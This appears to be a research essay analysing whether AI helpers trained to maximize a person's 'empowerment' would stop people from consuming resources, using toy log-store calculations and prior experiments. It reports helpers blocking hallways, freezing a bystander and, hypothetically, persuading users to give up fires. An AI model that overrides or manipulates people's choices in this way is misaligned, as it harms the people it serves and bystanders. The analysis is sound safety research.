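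A longer horizon solves the hallway problem because the leader can walk back out, but it wouldn't help with a burned log, which nobody can get back. The leader ate the apple when it got through, but the helper had blocked the way because of the hallway's shape, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a helper would object to eating.

In another of their experiments, a helper did help the leader use something up. In a foraging game, the two agents could pick an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. The helper earned nothing for apples and was rewarded only for the leader's *immediate choice*, which is how unpredictable the leader's next move is. Over five training runs, the leader did about as well with this helper as with one that received the same reward as the leader.

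The helper had a reason to assist because a leader waiting beside an apple does little else. Once they have picked it, the leader can head for any of the others. Before training the helper, Franzmeyer and colleagues compared how the leader did with two kinds of partner. With a partner that acted at random, the leader's immediate choice was 19.1% of its maximum, and the leader collected 4.0% of the possible reward. With a cooperative partner, the figures were 55.3% and 94.3%. But the apples were rewards, not a stock that the leader owned and could have saved. The score also gives no value to keeping an apple for later, since it covers only the next move. A helper with this reward can therefore favor consumption because the score hardly reflects what the leader gives up.

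### A third person in the grid

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) later studied how an assistant that learns to increase a user's empowerment affects a bystander. They built a set of grid worlds called Disempower-Grid, each containing all three. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less influence over future states than with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. This happened in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the conditions.

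In one layout, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway, where the box trapped the bystander. Stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. In another version, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four time steps. Its reward had no term for freezing, but it froze the bystander more often as training went on, and the user's empowerment rose as well.

Freezing a person is close to blocking their fireplace, and it shows that a helper trained only on empowerment can learn to interfere directly with a person when that raises its score. But the helper froze the bystander, not the user whose empowerment it was maximizing. Neither person could run out of anything, either. When one of them reached a goal, they earned a point and a new goal appeared in another open cell, so the number of goals never fell. Space was scarce in these worlds, but nobody used it up,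 because a hallway is free again as soon as somebody clears it.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user's reward fell significantly. A similar trade-off would arise if the two people shared a supply of logs, but these worlds had no supply to share.

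### The experiment that is missing

None of these helper experiments gives the person a stock that shrinks when they use it. A person does eat something in the Sushi gridworld, but the agent there was penalized for lost reachability and was not maximizing the person's empowerment. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* describes a coma pill that a person uses up, but only as a worked example. So there is no direct evidence here on whether a trained helper would stop people from spending, replace what they spend or persuade them to save. The argument that it would interfere is based on the arithmetic, the hovering copilot and the helpers that blocked or froze someone.

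A small grid world could test this. The user would have three logs and a fireplace, and would get one point for each fire. The helper could move boxes and block the fireplace with them. It could also switch off the user's habit of lighting fires, as a simple stand-in for persuasion. Its reward would be the user's points plus c times the user's empowerment, the same form as in the lander experiment.

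We can use the log game to predict when this helper would start to persuade. Suppose it must choose at the start between leaving the user alone and persuading them to give up fires for the whole episode. The user earns 3 points if left alone and none if persuaded, and the bits add up as they did in the log game. Persuasion gives the higher reward once c times the difference in bits between the two choices exceeds 3.

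| States in the episode | Total bits if left alone | Total bits if persuaded | Weight above which the helper persuades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.585 | 8 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 4.585 | 20 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 4.585 | 200 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 4.585 | 2,000 | 0.0015 |

Without discounting, a weight that is harmless in a short trial could produce a helper that opposes fires in a long one, so an experimenter would have to vary both the weight and the episode length. The helper should not be able to postpone fires in this version. If it could, it would have a reason to do so at every weight above zero in any episode of more than four states. This is because the user would get the same three points from burning the logs in the last three steps, and the full store would score 2 bits in every state until then.

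To rule out other effects, the experimenter should put the fireplace in the open, since a helper might otherwise block the way to it for the same reason the helper in Dead End blocked the hallway. The experimenter should also run a version in which the score doesn't depend on the number of logs. Burning a log then doesn't reduce empowerment, so a helper that still interferes must be responding to something else in the layout.

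This world is small enough that the experimenter could calculate the best policy exactly and compare it with what the helper learns. If the trained helper leaves the fires alone, it may have failed to discover persuasion during training, and a more capable helper with the same reward could still find it. If the best policy also leaves the fires alone at weights above those in the table, the prediction from the log game is wrong.

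The last step would be to replace the simulated user with people, as Du and colleagues did with the lander. Participants could earn points by lighting fires, with and without the empowerment term, while the experimenter recorded how many fires they lit and how many logs they had left. Du and colleagues asked their players whether the copilot had overridden useful controls. The same question would reveal whether the helper had blocked the fireplace. But participants whom the helper had talked out of lighting fires might well answer no, so the experimenter would also need to ask how much they wanted a fire before and after the game.

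## What does the measure leave out when something is consumed?

In the small grid world proposed above, the user earns points for lighting fires because the empowerment term counts only what the user could still do, not the fire itself. Comparing the log store with economists' standard model of a person using up a fixed stock shows what is missing.

### The cake-eating problem

In the cake-eating problem, a person has a cake that neither grows nor spoils, and decides at each step how much to eat and how much to leave. QuantEcon's *Optimal Savings I*, one of a series of online economics lectures, defines the value of a cake of size x as the most enjoyment the person can get from it from now on:

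v(x) = the maximum, over every amount c from 0 to x, of u(c) + γ v(x − c)

Here u(c) is the enjoyment of eating c now, v(x − c) is the value of the cake that is left, and γ is the discount factor. Discounting gives the person a reason to eat soon. But each extra spoonful at one sitting usually adds less enjoyment than the one before, which gives the person a reason to spread the cake over several steps. If u(c) is √c and γ is 0.9, the best plan is to eat 19% of the remaining cake at every step. BYU ACME's *Dynamic Programming*, a university lab exercise, uses the same u and γ for a cake of size 1 that can be eaten over five steps. Eating it all at the first step gives a total discounted enjoyment of 1, eating it all at the last gives about 0.66, and eating equal slices gives about 1.83.

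In the cake-eating model, the cake has value only because someone will eat it. QuantEcon shows that, under the best plan, having a little more cake in store is worth exactly as much as eating a little more now. If the person could never eat any of it, and eating nothing gave no enjoyment, a cake of any size would be worth zero.

The log store fits the same model. Suppose the person can now burn several logs in one step, enjoys a fire of c logs by √c, and has three steps in which to burn three logs. There is no discounting. The choice at the first step looks like this:

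| Logs burned at the first step | Enjoyment now | Most enjoyment still to come | Total | Empowerment of the logs left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.585 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 2.41 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 |

The empowerment figures are the same as before, because three steps were already enough to reach every smaller stock of logs. Each extra log burned lowers both empowerment and future enjoyment, but it raises present enjoyment, which empowerment leaves out. Someone maximizing total enjoyment burns one log, while someone maximizing empowerment burns none.

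Over the whole episode, the two measures rank the plans very differently. Summed empowerment is the same total as in the log game.

| Plan | Logs in the four states | Total enjoyment | Summed empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn one log per step | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 4.585 |
| Burn all three at the first step | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 | 2 |
| Burn all three at the last step | 3, 3, 3, 0 | 1.73 | 6 |
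| Never burn any | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 8 |

The hoarder ranks last by enjoyment but first by empowerment. Like enjoyment, empowerment ranks burning one log per step above burning all three immediately, but only because the logs stay in the store longer. Burning all three at the last step is no more enjoyable than burning them at the first, but its empowerment score is three times as high and exceeds that of the most enjoyable plan.

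The helper's total, like the cake equation, can be written as a reward now plus the discounted total from the next state. In the cake equation, the reward now is u(c), which depends on what the person uses. For the helper it is E(x), which depends on what the person has in store, so each log left on the shelf adds to the helper's reward in every period it stays there.

The problem remains if the state records whether a fire is burning as well as how many logs remain. A person with three logs then has seven possible end states after three steps: three logs without a fire, or two, one or no logs, each with or without a fire. Empowerment is 2.81 bits with three logs, 2.32 with two, 1.585 with one and 0 with none. Burning one log per step totals 6.71 bits, and never burning any totals 11.23. Empowerment now includes the option of having a fire lit three steps later, but a fire that is currently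 burning still adds nothing. Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the policy that used the options a different reward.

### Valuing options by their best use

Economists asked what a set of options is worth long before anyone defined empowerment. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered a person who chooses a set now and will later choose a single thing from it. This person never prefers a smaller set to a larger one that contains it, and may like two sets together better than either alone. Kreps proved that such a person behaves as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. The value of a set A can then be written as:

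value of A = Σ p(s) × (the most that taste s would get from anything in A), summed over the possible tastes s

Suppose a person is equally likely to want a bowl or a spoon tomorrow but doesn't yet know which. Getting the one they want is worth 1, and getting the other is worth 0. A guaranteed bowl or a guaranteed spoon is worth 0.5 today, but being able to choose between them tomorrow is worth 1. Adding a useless dial to the choice leaves its value at 1, because the person would never pick the dial. Counting the options gives 0 bits for the bowl alone, 1 bit for the bowl and spoon, and 1.585 bits with the dial added.

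On this account, options get their value from the person using one of them. Someone who kept the choice between a bowl and a spoon open forever would never have either.

In Kreps's setting the person chooses from the set only once, which is too simple for a stock that lasts several days. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* notes that existing theories of this kind cannot handle a consumption and savings problem, and supplies versions that can. These versions have the same recursive form as the cake equation, but the person is unsure how much they will want to consume later.

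The value of a fire can give a person reason to save a log or to burn it. Suppose they have one log and two evenings. Each evening is equally likely to be cold or mild, and a fire is worth 3 on a cold evening and 1 on a mild one. If tonight is mild, they should keep the log, which will be worth 2 on average tomorrow. If tonight is cold, they should burn it, because 3 is more than 2. Tomorrow they should burn it whatever the weather, since no evenings remain. An empowerment score with a rolling horizon is 1 bit with the log and 0 without it on both evenings, whatever the weather, so it is always higher if they keep the log.

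People also sometimes prefer a smaller set of options, as the protesters who wanted to be tied to a tree did. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's result by showing that the set of possible future tastes behind a person's choices is essentially unique, and by allowing for people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves. Someone who plans one fire a day, but knows they would burn all three logs on the first cold evening, might put two of them in a box that opens later. With the square-root enjoyment above, the box raises their total from 1.73 to 3. A rule that counts options cannot represent the wish for a box, because it never ranks a smaller set above a larger one that contains it.

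### Where counting comes from

There is also a theory behind counting. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank sets by the freedom they offer, and started from three axioms:

- *No choice.* Any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom, whatever the options are.
- *More choice.* Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
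- *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that anyone who accepts all three must rank sets by the number of options. A bowl alone and a spoon alone offer equal freedom, so by independence they remain equal when the dial is added to each. The dial alone and the bowl alone are also equal, so adding the spoon to each makes the pair dial and spoon equal to the pair bowl and spoon. All pairs are therefore equal. A pair offers more freedom than a single option, and adding a third option to both shows that three options offer more than two. The same argument extends to larger sets.

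In a world without chance, empowerment ranks states by how many end states a person can reach from them, so it satisfies all three axioms when the options are end states. Choosing an option leaves the person with one outcome, and the no-choice axiom ranks all situations with only one possible outcome equally. A warm evening and frostbite therefore both get the lowest possible rank.

Pattanaik and Xu were ranking degrees of freedom, not how well people's lives go, and they did not propose that anybody maximize the number of options. They called counting options a "naive principle". A person who has just chosen ranks low, which is harmless in a measure of freedom. But if a designer makes the same number a helper's only objective, the helper has a reason to prevent choices.

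### Sen on the option chosen

In standard economics, by contrast, the value of a consumer's options is just the value of the option they choose, as the economist Amartya Sen explains in *Freedom of Choice* (1987). Under this theory, a consumer who lost every other option would be just as well off as before. Sen questions this because people may value having a choice for its own sake as well as for what it gets them.

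Suppose a person has three logs and wants exactly one fire tonight, and a helper locks the log store and lights a one-log fire for them. Under standard theory, the person loses nothing, because they get the evening they would have chosen. If the empowerment calculation includes the helper, the person loses every option they had, and the fire adds nothing to the measure. If freedom matters for its own sake and the fire matters too, the assessment should include both, and someone has to decide how much each counts.

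Sen thought no one could avoid that decision, because combining a person's different abilities into one measure requires choosing weights, which is "inescapably evaluational". Counting hides the weights by making them all equal, so a dial position matters as much as a warm house. Sen also distinguished the extent of a person's freedom from its importance to their well-being, and both from its role in judging what is good for society. The log game ignores the first distinction when it treats a larger number of reachable stocks as a better life.

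Enjoyment alone would not be a good measure either. Sen describes a disabled person who has accepted being unable to move about and takes pleasure in small comforts. A measure of satisfaction would miss most of what this person lacks. Likewise, a helper that aimed only to make the person by the fireplace content could do so by getting them used to the cold.

Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing* surveys both approaches and ways of combining them. One simple combination is to rank plans by enjoyment and use the number of options only to break ties. In the log episode, this ranks burning one log per step first and hoarding last. Burning everything at the first step and burning everything at the last step tie on enjoyment, so the later fire ranks higher because it keeps options open for longer. This is close to the original advice of Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv to keep options open "everything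 else being equal".

### A guarantee and its assumptions

The tie-breaking rule needs to know what the person enjoys, and the main appeal of empowerment is that a helper can do without that knowledge. A theorem published in 2024 seems to offer the best of both, because it connects the person's empowerment to the reward they get without specifying their goal. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, proved it for effective empowerment, which depends on how the person and the helper actually behave:

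√(effective empowerment) ≤ (k / e) × (the person's average reward)

The average covers many goals that the person might have, and it lies between 0 and 1. The number e is about 2.718. The parameter k measures how reliably the person picks better actions. At k = 0 they choose at random, and at high k they almost always choose the best action. Effective empowerment is measured in natural units, each equal to about 1.44 bits. If k is 5 and effective empowerment is 1, the average reward must be at least e/5, or about 0.54. The result holds when the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, so that the empowerment term extends very far into the future.

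Myers and colleagues prove this in two steps. First, a state in the very distant future depends little on where the person is today, but it does depend on their goal, which shapes everything they do later. The distant state therefore cannot contain more information about today's action than the goal does. Second, they bound how closely today's action can be tied to the goal. The two are unrelated if the person chooses at random, and the person's choices depart from random only to the extent that some actions bring more reward than others. High effective empowerment therefore implies that a good deal of reward is available.

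The theorem assumes that every way of assigning rewards to states is equally likely, so wanting the store empty is as likely as wanting it full, and the positions of a useless dial are as likely to matter as anything else. It also gives rewards only to states. In the simplest log store, the state is only the number of logs, so the theorem doesn't cover the goal of a person who enjoys the burning itself unless the state also records the fire.

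The other assumption is that, given unlimited time, the person can reach any state from any other. Irreversible consumption violates it, because a person with two logs can never get back to three. A person with a full store can still reach every stock level, but the first step of the proof requires the distant future to be independent of the person's current state, whatever that state is.

How useful the guarantee is depends on what the person can do with the logs. If they can only burn them, the inequality still holds but becomes useless. A person with a finite k picks each available action some of the time, so sooner or later they burn every log. The store is then empty in the distant future whatever they do today, and effective empowerment tends to zero as γ approaches 1. The theorem then guarantees only that the average reward is at least zero.

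The inequality can be false if the logs can be made into different lasting objects. Suppose a person has one log and must carve it into a bowl or a spoon, and k is 1. Since the rewards lie between 0 and 1, they choose the better object at most 73% of the time, so their action carries at least 0.58 natural units of information. The object lasts forever, so the distant future shows which action they took. The square root of effective empowerment is at least 0.76, while the right-hand side of the inequality is at most 1/e, or about 0.37.

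This example removes the guarantee without showing that a helper would do harm, since the person gets a bowl or a spoon either way. The guarantee can also hold again if the supply can be replenished. Myers and colleagues point out that the assumption behind the guarantee holds in a world that restarts from a random state, as long as every state is a possible restart. A forest beside a store with an upper limit would also satisfy it, because the person could always get back to any stock level. Many experiments use worlds that restart, but a person's savings usually don't refill on their own.

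Even where both assumptions hold, the theorem gives only a lower bound on the person's reward. A helper could raise that bound from 0.3 to 0.4 while the person's actual reward fell from 0.9 to 0.5. The theorem also assumes the range of possible goals is fixed, so it does not cover a helper that talks the person out of wanting fires. Myers and colleagues warn that empowerment may conflict with a goal whose pursuit limits the person's other options. Their example is having a child, which leaves a family with far fewer choices of where to go on vacation. They do not want an assistant to get in the way of people having children.

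### What counting has in its favor

The measure leaves out u(c), which is the part of the problem a helper is least likely to know. The square root was an assumption about the person's tastes. If they prefer one huge bonfire, so that burning c logs at once is worth c² to them, burning all three together is worth 9 and burning one at each step is worth 3. A helper that wrongly assumed the square root would ration this person's logs. A helper that counts options makes no such assumption, so a designer can use it unchanged for people with either taste.

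This independence from tastes has practical advantages. Myers and colleagues paired a simulated cook with several kinds of helper in the kitchen game Overcooked. In the Cramped Room layout, their helper, which maximized the cook's effective empowerment, scored 91.3 points on average. A helper that acted at random scored 69.3, and one that tried to infer the cook's rewards scored 39.2. The empowerment helper also came first in the other two layouts, though by smaller margins, and in one of them it learned to wait for the cook to put an onion in a pot before adding another. These results give some support to the idea that a helper can do well without a model of what the person wants. But the ingredients in Overcooked never run out, so using one takes no options away from the cook, and all the cooks were simulated.

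When supplies do run out, leaving out enjoyment is different from being unsure about it. A helper that is unsure whether the person likes small fires or bonfires could average over both tastes, as in Kreps's formula. Burning one log at each step would then be worth 3 on average, burning all three at once 5.37, and never burning any 0, so the helper could rank hoarding last without knowing which taste the person has. Leaving out u(c) amounts to assuming that every use of a log is worth nothing in itself.

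Averaging over tastes requires the designer to list them, and the person's real taste may not be on the list. Helpers that guess a person's goal fail in the same way when the real goal is missing from their list. The list of tastes also needs to include that of people who prefer a full woodpile to a fire, and for them the best plan might be never to burn a log. The designer has to decide how much weight to give them, which is the kind of judgment Sen thought unavoidable.

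## Can a shorter horizon or a discount rate make spending acceptable?

Adding the missing enjoyment term means learning what the person likes, which an empowerment helper was supposed to avoid. An easier fix is to keep the formula and change its time settings, the horizon n and the discount factor γ. Franzmeyer and colleagues set the two separately for their helper, while *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses a single γ for both purposes.

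### How much of the store the horizon covers

Burning a log starts to cost bits only when the store holds no more logs than the horizon has steps. For a person who starts with six logs, the losses are:

| Logs before burning one | Loss at n = 1 | Loss at n = 3 | Loss at n = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
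| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the horizon is shortened from six steps to one, five of the six fires no longer reduce empowerment. Burning the last log reduces it by a full bit at every horizon, so a short-horizon helper accepts spending until the store is nearly gone, then penalizes the final fire as heavily as a long-horizon helper does.

A short horizon makes spending acceptable only by making the helper indifferent to losses. With six logs and a one-step horizon, the helper's score is the same whether the person burns five logs, a thief takes them or they rot under a leaking roof. The helper has no reason to mend the roof until one log is left. Salge and colleagues similarly note that an agent locked in a room whose walls are one step away has the same one-step score as an agent in an open field.

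Designers often set the horizon by hand. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone informally chose the shortest horizon that produced the effect they wanted in each experiment. This works when the designer knows which behavior to aim for, but a designer who already knows how much a person wants to consume has little need for a measure that ignores that person's preferences.

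### The saw at longer horizons

The horizon can also determine whether a purchase counts as a gain or a loss. Making a saw from one of three logs raises the one-step score but lowers the two-step score.

| Horizon | End states before making the saw | End states after making it | Change (bits) | End states after carving a bowl instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4 | 6 | +0.585 | 4 |
| 2 steps | 12 | 6 | −1 | 9 |
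| 3 steps or more | 16 | 6 | −1.415 | 9 |

With two steps, a person without a saw can reach twelve end states: six by carving up to two logs without the saw, and six by making the saw and carving up to two logs with it. Making the saw removes the first six and keeps the rest. A helper with a one-step horizon therefore prefers the saw to a bowl, while a helper with a two-step horizon prefers the bowl.

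More wood delays the point at which making the saw reduces empowerment, but doesn't prevent it. With thirteen logs, the saw adds 0.585 bits at one step, 0.32 at two, 0.16 at three and 0.07 at four. At five steps there are 66 end states both before and after making the saw, and at six the count falls from 94 to 91. As long as logs are plentiful, making the saw changes the number of end states at n steps by n(5 − n)/2.

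A very short horizon has the advantage of favoring tools and allowing most fires, but a short horizon also led the helper in Dead End to keep the leader out of the hallway.

### Adding up many horizons

One way to avoid picking n is to use every horizon at once. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, did this for agents that maximize their own empowerment before learning a task. In their grid world, a 32-step horizon gave nearly every cell the same score. Their *discounted empowerment* is:

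E₁ + λE₂ + λ²E₃ + …

The sum runs up to the length of the episode, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives longer horizons less weight. λ differs from γ, which weights later states.

In the log store, burning one of m logs causes no loss of empowerment at horizons shorter than m. Over a long episode, the weighted average loss across horizons is λᵐ⁻¹ · log₂((m + 1)/m). With λ = 0.9, burning the first of six logs reduces empowerment by 0.13 bits, the fourth by 0.34 and the last by 1. The loss rises gradually, so there is no longer a sudden point at which the helper starts to object. But every fire now causes some loss, however full the store, because the average always includes horizons long enough to cover all the logs.

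The designer also has to choose λ. For a person with three logs, the saw counts as a gain only if λ is below about 0.34.

### Matching the person's discount rate

Cannell's idea of matching the AI's discount rate to the person's, so that it accepts some loss of long-term wealth for short-term wealth, can work when a purchase gives the person options sooner. Suppose a person with three logs carves as fast as they can, and the horizon is one step. Without a saw, the successive states score 2, 2, 2 and 0 bits. If they make a saw first and then carve both remaining logs at once, the scores are 2, 2.585, 0 and 0. The helper favors the saw if 0.585γ > 2γ², which holds when the discount factor γ is below about 0.29. As Cannell intended, the helper accepts the trade only if it is impatient enough.

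A fire brings no options forward, because it provides none at any date. In the four-state log game, never burning beats burning one log per step by 0.415γ + γ² + 2γ³ bits:

| γ | Advantage of never burning (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.415 |
| 0.9 | 2.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 |

The advantage of keeping a log shrinks as the helper's discount factor γ falls, but it never becomes negative. At γ = 0 only the current state counts, and the helper is indifferent because nothing it does can change that state. This indifference depends on how the objective is written. In Schneider and colleagues' reinforcement learning objective, each reward comes from the state an action leads to, so a helper with γ = 0 would still prefer to keep the first of three logs, by 0.415 bits.

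Burning a log leaves the store no fuller at any later step, and a smaller store never has a higher score. Any rule that rises with the score at each moment, whether or not it adds up the scores, must therefore rank keeping the logs at least as high as burning them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) combines a person's power over time with a more elaborate formula, but still requires the total to rise with power at every moment. The formula has one discount parameter for the helper and another for how much a goal loses when the person attains it later. If a fire lowers the person's power from then on, no value of the helper's parameter can make lighting it rank higher than not lighting it.

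Matching their discount rates can even make the person and the helper disagree more. As the person becomes less patient, they want a fire tonight more, while a helper with the same impatience cares less whether they have one.

Lowering γ also weakens the case for using empowerment. Cannell claims that, as γ approaches 1, the plans that are best for a person's empowerment converge on the plans that are best for almost any values they might have. He accepts that the two diverge if γ is too far from 1. The guarantee in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also needs γ close to 1. In the log store, though, the plans don't converge even then. Someone who gets one point per fire and discounts at all should burn a log at every step, whether γ is 0.5 or 0.999, but the plan that is best for their empowerment is to burn none.

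Discounting does help when the helper's reward also includes the person's points. In the experiment proposed earlier, the helper would talk the person out of fires if the weight on empowerment was above a threshold, and that threshold kept falling as the episode got longer. If the designer discounts both points and bits at γ = 0.9, the threshold never falls below about 0.17, however long the episode. At γ = 0.99, it never falls below about 0.015. A designer could then choose one safe weight for both short trials and long deployments, at least in a world this simple.

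### Zhao's objection to the cut-off

Cannell conceded that a pure empowerment maximizer would oppose even a $100 meal, then narrowed the claim in the comments on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. The narrower claim is that empowerment approximates the long-term part of what people want, beyond some reasonable cut-off, and that something else has to cover the rest.

Zhao replied that nobody has a good way to set the cut-off. If it is too short, the measure is short-sighted, and if it is too long, the model "always gets you to hoard more money". A fixed length creates odd cases near the cut-off, and Zhao doubted that a self-adjusting one would be easy to build. All three problems appear in the log store. With a six-step horizon, the measure counts all six fires as losses. With a one-step horizon, it counts no loss from the theft of five logs. Moving the horizon from one step to two turns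 the saw from a gain into a loss.

Cannell's main answer was to use learned human values for the short term, on the grounds that people's short-term wants are much easier to model than their long-term ones. This seems the most promising of the replies. In its simplest form, the helper picks the number of logs for tonight's fire that maximizes:

enjoyment of tonight's fire + w × (empowerment of the logs left)

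Suppose a person has three logs, a fire of c logs is worth √c to them, and the horizon is three steps. If w is between about 0.71 and 1, the helper recommends burning one log each evening until the store is empty, which is the best plan. If w is above 1, it never recommends burning the last log. Above 1.71 it recommends saving two logs, and above 2.41 it recommends saving all three. If w is below 0.71, it recommends too large a fire on the first evening.

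The combination can work, but the right weight depends on the size of the store. With ten logs, a ten-step horizon and w = 0.8, the helper recommends burning six logs on the first evening, then two, one and one. Those four fires are worth 5.86 in total, compared with 10 for burning one log on each of ten evenings. Because empowerment is a logarithm, one log adds little to it when the store is large. Learning how much the person enjoys tonight's fire doesn't fix this, since the error is in the long-term part, which empowerment was supposed to get right.

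Zhao had considered a different design, in which a helper normally protects the person's options but switches to inferring and serving their goal when a separate module detects that they intend to commit to something. Zhao thought this would run into other problems. The module would have to recognize lighting a fire as a commitment before the helper objected.

Cannell also argued that the hovering copilot showed little because the landing game is too short. In a longer and more realistic version, the craft would have limited fuel and the pilot would die in a crash, so landing safely would be the best plan for empowerment. That is a fair point about the lander, because hovering uses fuel. But keeping a log on the shelf uses nothing up, so a longer horizon gives the helper no reason to allow a fire.

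Cannell also pointed out that people die, which limits how far ahead a helper has reason to look. In the log store, a known date of death works as a fixed deadline.

### Spending before a deadline

With a fixed deadline h steps away, a person with m logs scores log₂(min(m, h) + 1) bits, and h falls by one each step. A person who starts with three logs and three steps left scores 2, 1.585, 1 and then 0 bits whether they wait throughout or burn one log per step, so the helper has no reason to prefer waiting.

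With two logs and three steps left, the timing matters:

| Plan | Logs in the four states | Scores (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn, burn, wait | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1.585, 1, 0, 0 | 2.585 |
| Burn, wait, burn | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1.585, 1, 1, 0 | 3.585 |
| Wait, burn, burn | 2, 2, 1, 0 | 1.585, 1.585, 1, 0 | 4.17 |
| Never burn | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.585, 1.585, 1, 0 | 4.17 |

With a fixed deadline, burning a log loses bits of empowerment only while there are fewer logs than steps left. The deadline therefore makes late spending acceptable, but the helper doesn't encourage it, because leaving the logs unburned scores the same. Giving the person's enjoyment any positive weight in the helper's reward breaks the tie in favor of burning them. Under a rolling horizon, that weight had to be large enough to outweigh the lost bits.

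The person may still lose a lot by waiting. With three logs and ten steps, burning the logs in the first three steps gives a total empowerment of 4.585 bits, while burning them in the last three gives 18.585. But someone who gets one point per fire and discounts at γ = 0.9 values the early fires at 2.71 and the late ones at 1.30. Similarly, a helper that maximizes empowerment up to a known date of death would favor putting off pleasures until the end of the person's life.

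Nobody knows when the person will die, however. Suppose the person has a 10% chance of dying at each step, and the helper weights each later score by the chance that the person is still alive. This is the same as using a discount factor of 0.9 with no deadline. If each score uses a rolling horizon, the best plan is again to never burn a log. Cannell also expects posthumans to be potentially immortal, in which case they would have no deadline to spend before.

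A fixed deadline, such as the end of a monthly budget, produces the edge cases that Zhao predicted. On the last of thirty steps, the person can burn their only remaining log without lowering the helper's total. One step later a new month begins, and a log still on the shelf would be worth 1 bit in each of the next thirty states, so the helper would oppose the same fire it would have allowed the day before. If the designer instead postpones the deadline by a day every day to smooth out the jump, the deadline becomes a rolling horizon that is always thirty steps away, and each day the helper would rather the person waited.

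## Do measures based on goals, or on options actually used, avoid the problem?

A measure with a different horizon or discount rate still counts the futures that a person could bring about. Other researchers instead count the goals a person could attain, or measure how much the person's actual choices affect what follows.

### Counting goals instead of end states

Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity has no clear meaning in terms of what people are able to achieve. In their measure a goal is a set of states, those in which the person has what they want. The *attainment capability* C(s, g) is how well a person in state s could attain goal g if they were pursuing it:

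C(s, g) = 1, if s already belongs to g

C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′, if not

If the world ends outside g, the capability is 0. The average depends on a model of how someone pursuing g would behave, and on the helper's own behavior. The result is the probability that the person attains the goal, discounted for the time it takes. The person's power then combines all the goals they might have:

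I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over the goals g

The exponent ζ is above 1, so reliable goals count for more. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favor, two certain goals add up to 2, while four goals with a 50% chance each add up to 1.

Unlike empowerment, this formula has a term for the present, since a goal the person has already attained counts as 1. The two researchers' earlier formula, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, credited a goal only on arrival at the next state, so a goal already attained counted for nothing, even though one a step away counted in full.

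To see whether the new term helps, suppose a person has one log and can turn it into any one of three lasting objects in one step. Let γ be 0.9 and ζ be 2, and let each of the four states be a goal, including still having the log. The log contributes 1 and each object contributes 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 3.43, or 1.78 bits. Once the person has made an object, that object contributes 1 and the other goals are out of reach, so the score falls to log₂ 1, or 0 bits. The finished object contributes only as much as the log did, and the 0.81 from each of the three possible objects is gone.

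Removing the log as a goal lowers the starting score to log₂ 2.43, or 1.28 bits, but making an object still reduces the score to 0.

| Objects the log could become | Bits before, if having the log is a goal | Bits before, if it is not | Bits after making one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 1.28 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.19 | 3.02 | 0 |

The score rises only in the row with a single object and no goal for the log. In general, attaining one of N mutually exclusive goals raises the score only if N × 0.81 is below 1. At this discount factor, that requires N = 1, so the person never had a choice to lose.

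Heitzig and Potham's axioms rule out even that case. One of them, coverage, requires every state to belong to at least one goal, which guarantees that a person's power is never negative, so the log must belong to a goal too. If the goals are mutually exclusive and nothing more can follow from the finished object, its maker scores 0 bits, the lowest possible score under the axioms.

The axioms allow goals to overlap, and overlapping goals can turn the loss into a gain. Suppose the log can only become a bowl, and the list contains k goals that the bowl would fulfill, such as having something to eat from and having a present to give. The total is 1 + 0.81k before the carving and k after it. With five such goals, carving is a slight loss, and with six it is a slight gain. So the designer can make the same bowl count as a gain by dividing the goals more finely. Heitzig and Potham recognize this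 weakness and suggest, in an appendix, replacing the list with a rule that makes each state a separate goal. Under that rule, carving again lowers the measure from 1.78 bits to 0.

The log store with three logs gives the same answer under that rule. Here is what burning each log costs:

| Log burned | Loss of empowerment (bits) | Loss of goal-based power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.415 | 0.28 |
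| Second | 0.585 | 0.45 |
| Third | 1 | 0.86 |

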